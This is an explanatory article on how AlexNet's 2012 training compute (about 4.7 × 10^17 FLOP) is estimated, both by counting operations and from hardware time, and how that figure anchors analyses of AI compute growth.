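# The training compute of AlexNet and its use as a baseline for AI compute trends

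## What was AlexNet, and how is training compute measured?

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 it won the ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest, by a wide margin. Training it took about 4.7 × 10^17 additions and multiplications. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, used that training run as the starting point for a trend in which the computation behind prominent AI models doubled every 3.4 months. Researchers who chart the growth of AI still use AlexNet as a landmark. The growth rate they find depends partly on where they start measuring, so it also depends on what AlexNet's training run consisted of and how they count its computation.

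### The network and its training run

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her students completed in 2009. Li started the ImageNet contest in 2010, and for two years the best systems improved only marginally, according to Hsu (2025), *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Sutskever believed that neural networks would improve with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written code to train such networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for 3D graphics that do many multiplications in parallel. He extended the code to run on several GPUs and trained the network on a computer with two NVIDIA cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

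The basic facts about AlexNet's training run come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), published in the NeurIPS proceedings. The network has eight trainable layers. Five are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. The other three are fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Together the layers have about 60 million parameters, the numbers (mostly connection weights) that training adjusts.

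The training set held roughly 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The team trained the network for about 90 epochs, or full passes through the set, which makes about 108 million image presentations. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each, because the network was too big to fit in the memory of one.

The Toronto entry won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The top-5 error rate is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the system's top five predictions. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but the compute figure that analysts quote covers training only one network.

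Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of the network. They expected to get better results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

### Why count operations?

OpenAI named three things that drive AI forward: better algorithms, data, and the computation available for training. Algorithmic progress has no good unit, and the number of images in a dataset is a poor guide to their quality. But OpenAI called computation "unusually quantifiable", and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, likewise chose it as the "most readily quantified factor" of the three. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter for models that need scrutiny because it is "easily measurable, and externally verifiable", though not as the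 sole basis for regulation.

AlexNet shows how training compute can be estimated externally. The 2012 paper doesn't include the total number of operations, but it does include the layer sizes, the number of images and epochs, the type of GPU and the days of training. OpenAI used these details to work out a total six years later.

Analysts usually count only the operations in the final training run of one model. This excludes trial runs and the computation used to run the finished model for users. OpenAI preferred this measure to the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre because it expected compute per model to track most closely how powerful the best models are.

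Training compute is an input to AI research, and a good idea can require relatively little of it. OpenAI estimates that the first Transformer, a 2017 model whose design underlies today's large language models, took only about 16 times as much compute to train as AlexNet had five years earlier.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the computer feeds an image through the layers in order. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. A formula called the loss then measures the gap between those probabilities and the correct label as a single number.

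The backward pass works out how to change every weight so that the loss falls. It starts at the last layer and moves towards the first, and at each layer it does two jobs. Suppose a layer computes *z* = *Wa*, where *a* is the list of inputs, *W* the table of weights and *z* the list of outputs. From the layer above comes δ, the rate at which the loss changes with each output. The computer then needs

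- the rate of change of the loss with each weight, δ*a*ᵀ, in order to adjust *W*;
- the rate of change of the loss with each input, *W*ᵀδ, in order to hand it down to the layer below.

Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward step *Wa* did. The backward pass therefore costs about two forward passes, and the pair costs about three. This gives the standard formula:

training compute ≈ 3 × (operations in one forward pass) × (training examples) × (epochs)

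The factor of three is an approximation. The first layer has no layer below it to pass results to, so its backward step skips the second job and takes only as much computation as its forward step. If the first layer does a tenth of the forward work, the forward and backward passes together take as much computation as 2.9 forward passes. Updating the weights also takes some arithmetic, but Krizhevsky and colleagues did that once per batch of 128 images, so it adds little to the total. Epoch AI derived the two-to-one ratio in this way and then checked it with a profiler, a program that logs the operations a chip performs. The counts matched for small test networks, with a ratio of one to one in the first layer and two to one in the others. However, the profiler had known faults, and the researchers had to correct some of its counts by hand.

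For example, AlexNet's second fully connected layer links 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others, so it has about 16.8 million weights. A forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 33.6 million operations. The forward and backward passes together take about 101 million operations per image, or 1.1 × 10^16 over the 108 million image presentations in training. The layer holds 28% of the network's parameters but accounts for roughly 2% of its training compute (own calculation).

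The convolutional layers account for most of the remaining computation. They have few weights but apply each one at many positions in the image. A common shortcut for language models, counting six operations per parameter per training example, therefore greatly underestimates AlexNet's training compute. It gives 3.9 × 10^16 operations, about a twelfth of the accepted figure (own calculation).

### Units of work and units of speed

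A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. Analysts count each operation as one FLOP whether the chip works at high or low numerical precision. A multiply-add is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two FLOP. But according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software counts it as one because the chip carries it out as a single instruction. Mixing the two conventions leads to an error of a factor of two.

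Speed is a separate quantity, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviations invite confusion, because "FLOPS" with a capital S can mean either. A petaFLOP (PF) is 10^15 FLOP, an amount of work. A petaflop/s-day (pfs-day) is also an amount of work: what a machine does in a day if it keeps up 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, in a chart caption that the research group AI Impacts reproduces. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

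1 pfs-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

and AlexNet's total converts as

4.7 × 10^17 ÷ 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 0.0054 pfs-days.

OpenAI's caption and Epoch AI both round one pfs-day to 10^20 operations. The rounded value puts AlexNet's training compute at 0.0047 pfs-days, which is 14% too low. The number is small because the unit dates from a time of larger training runs. Runs of about one pfs-day first appeared around 2016.

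Papers often report hardware and time instead of operations. A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day, so AlexNet took 10 to 12 of them. To turn GPU-days into FLOP one needs the chip's peak speed, the most it could do in theory. NVIDIA calculates this as the number of processing cores, times the clock rate, times two, because each core can do one multiply-add per tick. The specification sheet *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011) lists 512 cores and a peak of 1,581 billion FLOP/s, which fits a clock of 1.544 GHz:

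512 × 1.544 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s

At that speed, one GPU-day on a GTX 580 would be 1.37 × 10^17 FLOP. GPU-days from different years are not directly comparable because newer chips are faster. An NVIDIA V100, a later data-centre chip, has a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s at lower precision, so it can perform up to 79 times as many operations in a day as a GTX 580.

No training run reaches peak speed. Chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips, and some of the work doesn't split evenly among thousands of small processors. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, which gives 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP for a day on a GTX 580. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% when it ran convolutional networks on single GPUs, and *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs across many chips. The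 assumed utilisation can therefore change an estimate by a factor of about two, and Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the network's design when a paper gives enough detail.

### Doubling times and fitted trends

Once enough models have a FLOP figure and a date, one can ask how fast the figures grow. The usual answer is a doubling time, the number of months in which compute doubles along the trend. If the doubling time is *d* months, a year contains 12/*d* doublings, and compute grows each year by a factor of

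2^(12/*d*)

If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it doubles 3.53 times a year, which multiplies it by about 11.5. If it doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 4 each year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by 1,024.

Some authors give the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, per year. The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* states that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOMs a year.

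| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 1.06 |
| 5.2 months | 5.0 times | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 0.60 |
| 12 months | 2 times | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.15 |

Converting rounded growth rates into doubling times can mislead. OpenAI described its 3.4-month doubling time as roughly a factor of 10 each year, but a factor of exactly 10 would mean doubling every 3.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 5.7 months for models from 2012 to 2022, but converting the rounded slope gives 6.0 months.

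Real models never fall exactly on a trend line, so analysts fit one by log-linear regression. They plot the logarithm of each model's compute against the date and find the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and its slope gives the growth rate.

Take four invented models, released a year apart, with training compute of 10^17, 10^18, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. Their logarithms are 17, 18, 18 and 19, with a mean of 18. The dates, measured from their own midpoint, are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 years. To get the slope, multiply each date by that model's distance from the mean logarithm, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared dates:

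(1.5 + 0 + 0 + 1.5) ÷ (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 OOMs per year

That is growth of about 4 times a year, or a doubling every six months.

If the first model had used 10^16 FLOP instead of 10^17, the slope would rise to 0.9 and the doubling time would fall to four months. The same tenfold cut to the second model would raise the slope only to 0.7, for a doubling time of 5.2 months. Points at either end of the date range affect the slope most, and in a short series the first one can change the estimated doubling time considerably.

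## How was AlexNet's training compute estimated?

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Multiplying the number of arithmetic operations that the network's design requires for each image by the number of image presentations gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Multiplying training time by the speed of the graphics cards gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

### Counting the operations for one image

At each position in a convolutional layer, each filter multiplies a small block of inputs by its weights and adds up the products to get one output. The number of multiply-adds in the layer is therefore

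multiply-adds = (inputs per output) × (number of outputs)

In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels, so each output takes 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiply-adds. The layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions each, which produces 290,400 outputs and takes 105 million multiply-adds. Multiplying the number of outputs by the multiply-adds per output also works for a fully connected layer.

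The later layers work on smaller grids. After the first, second and fifth layers comes a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and moves the window two places at a time. Pooling shrinks the grid from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27, then to 13 × 13, and finally to 6 × 6. These sizes and the filter dimensions that Krizhevsky and colleagues published are enough to fill in the whole table (own calculation):

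| Layer | Inputs per output | Outputs | Multiply-adds (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 105 | 15% |
| Convolutional 2 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 224 | 31% |
| Convolutional 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 150 | 21% |
| Convolutional 4 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 112 | 15% |
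| Convolutional 5 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 75 | 10% |
| Fully connected 1 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 | 4,096 | 38 | 5% |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 | 2% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4 | 1% |
| Total | | 659,272 | 724 | 100% |

The unrounded total is 724.4 million. The second convolutional layer alone does almost a third of the work.

The team spread the network over two graphics cards, putting half of the filters on each, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. As a result, each filter in the second layer reads only 48 of the first layer's 96 channels. Filters in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers also take input only from their own card. The split halves the number of multiply-adds in these three layers. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers read from both cards, so the split doesn't reduce their multiply-adds.

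Other published counts agree with these numbers. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on hardware for neural networks, puts AlexNet at 724 million multiply-adds per image. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists 211 million FLOP for the first layer and 448 million for the second, which is two FLOP for every multiply-add in the table. It also gives the number of parameters as 60,965,224. The weights implied by the table, plus one bias (an added constant) per filter or neuron, add up to exactly that number (own calculation), so the layer sizes are almost certainly right.

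The 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues describes the input as 224 × 224 pixels, which doesn't match the size of the network's second layer unless the program pads the edges. Without padding, an 11-pixel filter that moves four pixels at a time fits 54 times across 224 pixels, but it fits 55 times across 227 pixels, the input size that *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* uses. Of these two counts, only 55 is consistent with the second layer's 186,624 neurons, which require a 27 × 27 grid. Pooling a 54 × 54 grid would give only 26 × 26.

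The paper also lists 253,440 neurons for the first layer instead of 290,400. The whole network would have about 659,000 neurons with the larger figure and 622,000 with the smaller one, so the larger figure better fits the 650,000 given in the abstract. Even if the smaller figure were correct, it would lower the multiply-adds by less than 2% (own calculation).

The formula for convolutional layers in Epoch AI's guide to its database is wrong. It multiplies by the input's height and width a second time instead of by the filter's. Using it for AlexNet's first layer would give about 9 × 10^10 operations instead of 2.1 × 10^8. The table in Epoch AI's older guide has the correct formula, but a worked example below it uses the faulty one. Epoch AI's published figure for AlexNet doesn't contain this error.

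### From one image to the whole training run

With two FLOP per multiply-add, a factor of three for the forward and backward passes, 1.2 million images and 90 epochs, the total is

724.4 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 = 4.69 × 10^17 FLOP

Each epoch accounts for 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP of this.

OpenAI's version of the same calculation starts from 0.75 billion operations per image and arrives at 470 PF, or 0.0054 pfs-days. But 0.75 billion would give 486 PF, or 0.0056 pfs-days. The exact count gives 469 PF, or 0.0054 pfs-days, so OpenAI probably calculated with the exact count and rounded it only for print. OpenAI's label for the figure, "0.75 GFLOPS", is also misleading because the figure counts multiply-adds, which the formula then doubles.

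The formula leaves out some arithmetic and includes some that the program may not have done. The following estimates are own calculations.

- *Steps between the layers.* After the first two convolutional layers, AlexNet rescales each output according to the outputs of neighbouring filters. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* puts the first of these steps at 12 million FLOP and the pooling after it at 0.3 million. Scaled to the size of the second layer, all of this adds about 1.4% to a forward pass. Adding biases and setting negative outputs to zero take another 0.1%.
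- *Weight updates.* The update rule in the 2012 paper takes about six operations per parameter for each batch, which adds less than 0.1% to the total.
- *The first layer's backward step.* This layer needs only half of the usual backward arithmetic and does 15% of the forward work, so the two passes together cost 2.85 forward passes instead of 3. This lowers the total by 5%, to 4.47 × 10^17 FLOP.
- *Dropout.* During training, the team switched off a random half of the neurons in the first two fully connected layers for each image, a technique that keeps a network from memorising its training set. A program that skipped those neurons would save nearly 5%. Common implementations do the arithmetic anyway and multiply the result by zero, as Epoch AI points out, so dropout usually saves nothing.
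- *Validation.* The team lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, whenever the error on a separate set of images stopped falling. Running 50,000 validation images through the network once per epoch would add 1.4%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues found that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed. The 90 epochs already include those extra steps.

The team's data augmentation doesn't change the count either. The program cut a random 224 × 224 patch from each 256 × 256 image and sometimes mirrored it. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe this as enlarging the training set by a factor of 2,048, but an epoch still had 1.2 million images because augmentation only changed which version of each photograph the network received on each pass. The main processor prepared the patches while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so the team called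 augmentation "in effect, computationally free".

### Choices that change the count

The number of images is rounded. The training set for the 2012 contest is usually given as 1.28 million images, which raises the total to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The text of the 2012 paper has 1.2 million, while the abstract listed with it in the NeurIPS proceedings has 1.3 million. The number of epochs is also approximate, as the team wrote "roughly 90 cycles". The total would be 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP with 85 epochs and 5.0 × 10^17 with 95.

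Larger differences come from whether the count accounts for the network's split across two cards. Many later descriptions ignore the split, because later cards had enough memory for the whole network. *MPNA* (2018), a paper on a chip for running neural networks, lists 1.07 billion multiply-adds for the convolutional layers and 58.6 million for the fully connected ones. The fully connected figure matches the table above. The convolutional figure is about 60% higher than the table's 666 million, as one would expect if every filter in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input from all the channels in the previous layer. Counted this way, training would take 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

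The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an estimate that falls in between. Its chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* puts a forward pass at about a billion multiply-adds and training at about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The billion probably comes from a different version of the network, rather than from rounding up 724 million. The textbook builds AlexNet without the split, with a 54 × 54 grid in the first layer, for grey images in ten categories. Its layer table adds up to 938 million multiply-adds. With colour images and 1,000 categories, the total would be 1.01 billion (own calculation), so a billion is accurate for an unsplit AlexNet with slightly smaller grids.

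The last choice is the unit. A multiply-add counted as one FLOP halves the total, to 2.3 × 10^17.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (724.4 million multiply-adds, 1.2 million images, 90 epochs) | 4.69 × 10^17 | – |
| First layer's backward step counted exactly | 4.47 × 10^17 | −5% |
| 0.75 billion multiply-adds | 4.86 × 10^17 | +4% |
| 1.28 million images | 5.01 × 10^17 | +7% |
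| One billion multiply-adds | 6.48 × 10^17 | +38% |
| No split across two cards | 7.36 × 10^17 | +57% |
| Multiply-add counted as one FLOP | 2.35 × 10^17 | −50% |

*(Own calculations.)*

Two of these mistakes partly cancel, which can make them harder to notice. Someone who ignores the split and also counts a multiply-add as one FLOP gets 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is only 22% too low.

### Estimating from hardware time

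The second method needs no knowledge of the network's design. It starts from the five to six days of training on two GTX 580 cards, or 10 to 12 GPU-days. OpenAI took the middle of that range, a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s per card and a utilisation of 33%:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 s/day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives the result as 500 PF, or 0.0058 pfs-days. A utilization of exactly 0.33 would give 496 PF, or 0.0057 pfs-days, so OpenAI probably used one third. Its calculation for AlexNet uses a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but two of its other calculations use 1.54 × 10^12 for the same card. *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* supports the higher figure.

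Utilisation is a much larger source of uncertainty. At one third of peak speed, five days of training would take 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP and six days 5.5 × 10^17. Epoch AI recommends assuming 40% for networks other than large language models, which gives 6.0 × 10^17 for 5.5 days. The range of 30% to 75% that it measured for convolutional networks on single cards would give 4.5 × 10^17 to 1.1 × 10^18 for the same period (own calculations).

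OpenAI based its 33% on experience and warned that the method "can easily be off by a factor of 2 or occasionally more". It used both methods wherever it could, and its appendix gives both results for five systems:

| System | By counting (PF) | By hardware time (PF) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 470 | 500 | 1.06 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7,300 | 8,100 | 1.11 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 8,524 | 10,000 | 1.17 |
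| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 26,000 | 21,000 | 0.81 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 | 1.47 |

The estimates from the two methods agree well. OpenAI gives VGG's hardware-time estimate as 10,000 PF, but the factors it lists multiply to 8,700 PF, which is even closer to the operation count. The agreement for DeepSpeech2 depends on OpenAI's assumption of 50% utilisation. The usual 33% would have given about 14,000 PF, roughly half of the operation count (own calculations). Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models of its choosing and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7.

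### What utilisation did the two cards achieve?

Since the count is the more exact of the two results, one can turn the second method round and work out the utilisation instead of assuming it. At peak speed, two GTX 580s would do 1.50 × 10^18 FLOP in 5.5 days. AlexNet's training took 4.69 × 10^17, so the cards ran at

4.69 × 10^17 ÷ 1.50 × 10^18 ≈ 31%

of their peak. If training took six days the figure is 29%, and if it took five days it is 34%. Each card averaged about 0.49 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and together they processed about 227 images per second (own calculations).

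This utilisation is close to the 33% that OpenAI assumed, which is why the two methods agree. Their agreement rules out a large error, because the count uses layer sizes and numbers of images, while the other method uses days and chip speeds. But it doesn't show whether the count should include the split. Ignoring the split would imply a utilisation of 49%, well within the range that Epoch AI measured. Counting a multiply-add as one FLOP would imply 16%, which is low but possible. Only the description of the network in the 2012 paper shows which count is right.

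A comparison in the same paper suggests that the two cards lost little time exchanging data. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a smaller network on one card, with half as many filters in the first four convolutional layers and the other layers at full width. They report that the two-card network took "slightly less time to train". The smaller network needs about 392 million multiply-adds per image. The full network needs 724 million, or 362 million per card, which is 7.5% less. Because the two-card network also trained slightly faster, exchanging data between the cards can't have taken more than about 8% of its training time (own calculation, assuming that both networks trained on the same number of images). Most of the gap between 31% and full speed must therefore have arisen within each card.

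### The same network on other cards

Later researchers trained AlexNet, or a very similar network, on newer hardware. Their training times show how well the second method works when the arithmetic stays the same and only the hardware and software change.

Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, trained a variant of AlexNet for exactly 90 epochs on a single NVIDIA K20. Training took 98.05 hours, or 4.1 GPU-days, compared with 10 to 12 GPU-days for the original. The variant had a single column of layers instead of two halves on separate GPUs. Krizhevsky reports that it had 0.2% more parameters and 2.4% fewer connections than the 2012 network. Each connection takes one multiply-add, so the run required about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI puts the K20's peak speed at 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so utilisation was 37% (own calculation).

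The filter numbers in a footnote to the 2014 paper (64, 192, 384, 384 and 256) don't match that description. They give a network with 1.4% more parameters and 16% more multiply-adds than AlexNet. A fourth layer with 256 filters instead of 384 would produce the stated 0.2% difference in parameters and 1.4% fewer multiply-adds, so the footnote probably has the wrong number for that layer. If the footnote is right, the K20's utilisation was 44% (own calculations).

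A team at Facebook used faster GPUs but achieved a much smaller fraction of their rated speed. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan, Adams and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's structure for 100 epochs on up to four NVIDIA Titans. Training on one Titan took 10.5 days. Krizhevsky cites this result as 226.8 hours, which is 10.5 days scaled down to 90 epochs. NVIDIA rated the Titan at about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, nearly three times as fast as a GTX 580, but the single-Titan run used only 13% of that speed.

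With more cards, utilisation fell further. Yadan and colleagues first divided the network between two Titans, as the Toronto team had done, and cut the time to 6.6 days. They also tried giving each card a complete copy of the network and a share of every batch of images. This took seven days with two Titans and 7.2 with four. The cards had to exchange results after every batch, and each of the four received only 64 images at a time, too few to keep its processors busy.

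The next table compares the count for each run with the total that the second method would give at a utilisation of 33%.

| Hardware | Training time | GPU-days | FLOP by counting | FLOP at 33% utilisation | Actual utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GTX 580s (Krizhevsky and colleagues) | 5–6 days | 10–12 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 29–34% |
| 1 K20 (Krizhevsky) | 98.05 hours | 4.1 | 4.6 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 37% |
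| 8 K20s (Krizhevsky) | 15.68 hours | 5.2 | 4.6 × 10^17 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 29% |
| 1 Titan (Yadan and colleagues) | 10.5 days | 10.5 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 13% |
| 2 Titans, divided network (Yadan and colleagues) | 6.6 days | 13.2 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 10% |
| 4 Titans, divided batches (Yadan and colleagues) | 7.2 days | 28.8 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 5% |

*(FLOP and utilisation are own calculations. The Titan runs lasted 100 epochs and the others 90.)*

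For Krizhevsky's own runs, the second method's estimate is within about 15% of the count. For Facebook's, it is 2.6 times the count with one Titan and seven times the count with four. The chips can't explain this difference, because a K20 has a lower peak speed than a Titan but trained the network in less than half the time. Most of the difference must come from the software. Krizhevsky was unusually good at writing fast code for graphics cards, which is partly why OpenAI's default of 33% suits AlexNet. If the only evidence had been a report of 10.5 days on one Titan, the same default would have put AlexNet's training compute above 10^18 FLOP.

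GPU-days are an even worse guide to computation, because nearly the same arithmetic took from 4 to 29 GPU-days within two years of the original run.

### Published estimates and their margins of error

| Source | Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Counting operations | 4.7 × 10^17 | Aims for a factor of 2 to 3 |
| OpenAI | Hardware time | 5.0 × 10^17 | A factor of 2, occasionally more |
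| Epoch AI | Database entry | 4.7 × 10^17 | A factor of 3, if graded "Confident" |
| Dive into Deep Learning | Counting, with a rounded billion multiply-adds | 6.5 × 10^17 | None |

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how uncertain they are. "Confident" means there should be a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31. A figure is graded "Confident" if researchers can derive it from published details without assumptions. A figure for AlexNet's training compute should qualify, since the 2012 paper gives the necessary details.

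The match between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's estimates is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI says its estimation methods are largely based on OpenAI's. The separate count in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* and the exact match in the number of parameters are better evidence.

AlexNet's total is less uncertain than a factor of 3, which would allow anything between 1.6 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI and Epoch AI chose these margins to cover many models, including some whose developers published far less. For AlexNet, the remaining uncertainties are the exact number of images and epochs, the first layer's backward pass, dropout and a few minor operations. Together they would change the total by only about 15%, even if all the errors were in the same direction (own calculation).

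## What did the winning 2012 entry use beyond the one run that is counted?

The standard figure of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP covers the training of one network, which had a top-5 error rate of 18.2%. The Toronto team reached the winning 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which it had first trained on about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Training all seven took perhaps 8 to 30 times the computation in the standard figure. The range is wide because the team didn't report how many times it trained the two networks on the full set of 15 million images.

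### The seven networks

Networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, so averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors. As Krizhevsky and colleagues noted in the slides for their talk on the network, its outputs are already probabilities, so one can combine several networks without rescaling anything. The 2012 paper gives these error rates for the contest's images:

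| Networks | Top-5 error, validation images | Top-5 error, test images |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18.2% | – |
| Five, averaged | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One, pre-trained on the larger set | 16.6% | – |
| Seven, averaged (the five and two pre-trained) | 15.4% | 15.3% |

For pre-training, the team added a sixth convolutional layer and trained the network to classify the images in the whole Fall 2011 release of ImageNet. It then fine-tuned the network by continuing to train it on the contest's 1,000 categories. One network trained this way did almost as well as the average of five networks without pre-training.

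The single network would also have won, with an error rate about 8 points below that of the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning entry's margin was 10.9 points. The official results from ImageNet (2012) also list a second Toronto entry, which used only the supplied training images and had an error rate of 16.4%.

The names of the two submitted files mostly fit the paper's account. One name contains five labels (131, 137, 145, 135 and 145f) and the other contains seven. ImageNet doesn't explain the labels, but these counts match the paper's if each label stands for a network. However, the longer name repeats only four of the five labels and adds three (141, 146.2009 and 146.2011). If each label is a network, the winning entry had three networks that the smaller entry lacked, while the paper mentions two.

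### The computation behind the entry

The estimates under this heading are own calculations. Five networks of AlexNet's size cost

5 × 4.69 × 10^17 ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP

and one pass of one network through 15 million images costs at least

724.4 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 15 × 10^6 ≈ 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP

That single pass takes 14% as much compute as the whole standard run. If each of the two pre-trained networks made *E* passes, the entry used about as much compute as 5 + 0.28*E* standard runs. The next table illustrates this with *E* = 10 and with *E* = 90, the number of passes in the standard run.

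| Pre-training epochs | Two pre-trained networks (FLOP) | Whole entry (FLOP) | Multiple of the standard figure | Days on two GTX 580s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 7.8 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 30 | 165 |

Both totals are somewhat low for the number of epochs assumed. They omit fine-tuning, which would add two standard runs if it took 90 epochs for each network, and the sixth convolutional layer, whose size the team didn't publish. They also omit the larger output layer, which needs 90 million multiply-adds per image for 22,000 categories, compared with 4 million for 1,000. This adds 12% to the compute for each pre-training pass. If the third unfamiliar label in the winning file name stood for another pre-trained network in place of an ordinary one, the higher total would rise from 30 to about 42.

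The limited time before the contest makes the lower end more likely. The last column assumes that the two cards processed images as fast as in the standard run. At that speed, pre-training two networks for 90 epochs would have taken about 137 days. The data came out in autumn 2011 and the contest was in autumn 2012, so this would have used more than a third of the available time, and Krizhevsky needed the same machine for everything else.

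The slides by Krizhevsky and colleagues list 630 million connections for the network, 13% fewer than the layer sizes imply. Using that number would lower all the FLOP totals by 13% but leave the multiples unchanged.

Running the finished networks on the test images took little compute by comparison. For each image, the team averaged a network's predictions over ten patches: the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of these five. Running seven networks on ten patches from each of 150,000 images comes to about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 3% of one training run.

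### Trial runs and tuning

According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's parameters and retraining it. Nobody has published a count of those training runs.

The 2012 paper contains evidence of some of the uncounted runs. Its main results are for the 2010 contest, whose test labels were public, so the team must have trained at least one more full network on that year's images. The paper also reports that error rose when the team left out the rescaling between neighbouring filters, used pooling windows that didn't overlap, or removed one of the middle layers. Each comparison required another trained network. The team also chose the constants in the rescaling step by checking results on validation images, which probably took several more runs.

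In the abstract listed with the proceedings, Krizhevsky and colleagues may describe an earlier version of the network. They report 500,000 neurons and a top-5 error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 test images, compared with 650,000 neurons and 17.0% in the final paper. The most likely explanation is that the team trained a smaller network to completion, wrote the abstract, and then replaced the network with a better one.

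Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues released one precursor, a paper on dropout, a few months before the contest. OpenAI estimates the training compute for that work at 184 PF, based on four days on one GTX 580. That is about 40% of AlexNet's figure, and OpenAI plots it on its chart as a separate system.

The team may have done many more runs, judging by the labels in its contest files. These go from 131 to 146, and the file for a second contest task, in which systems also had to locate the object, adds a component labelled 144. If the team numbered its experiments from one, it had done well over a hundred. On the bedroom computer, 146 full-size runs of 5.5 days each would have taken more than two years, so many would have to have been short or small, or done on other machines. The numbers may also count something else, such as versions of the code.

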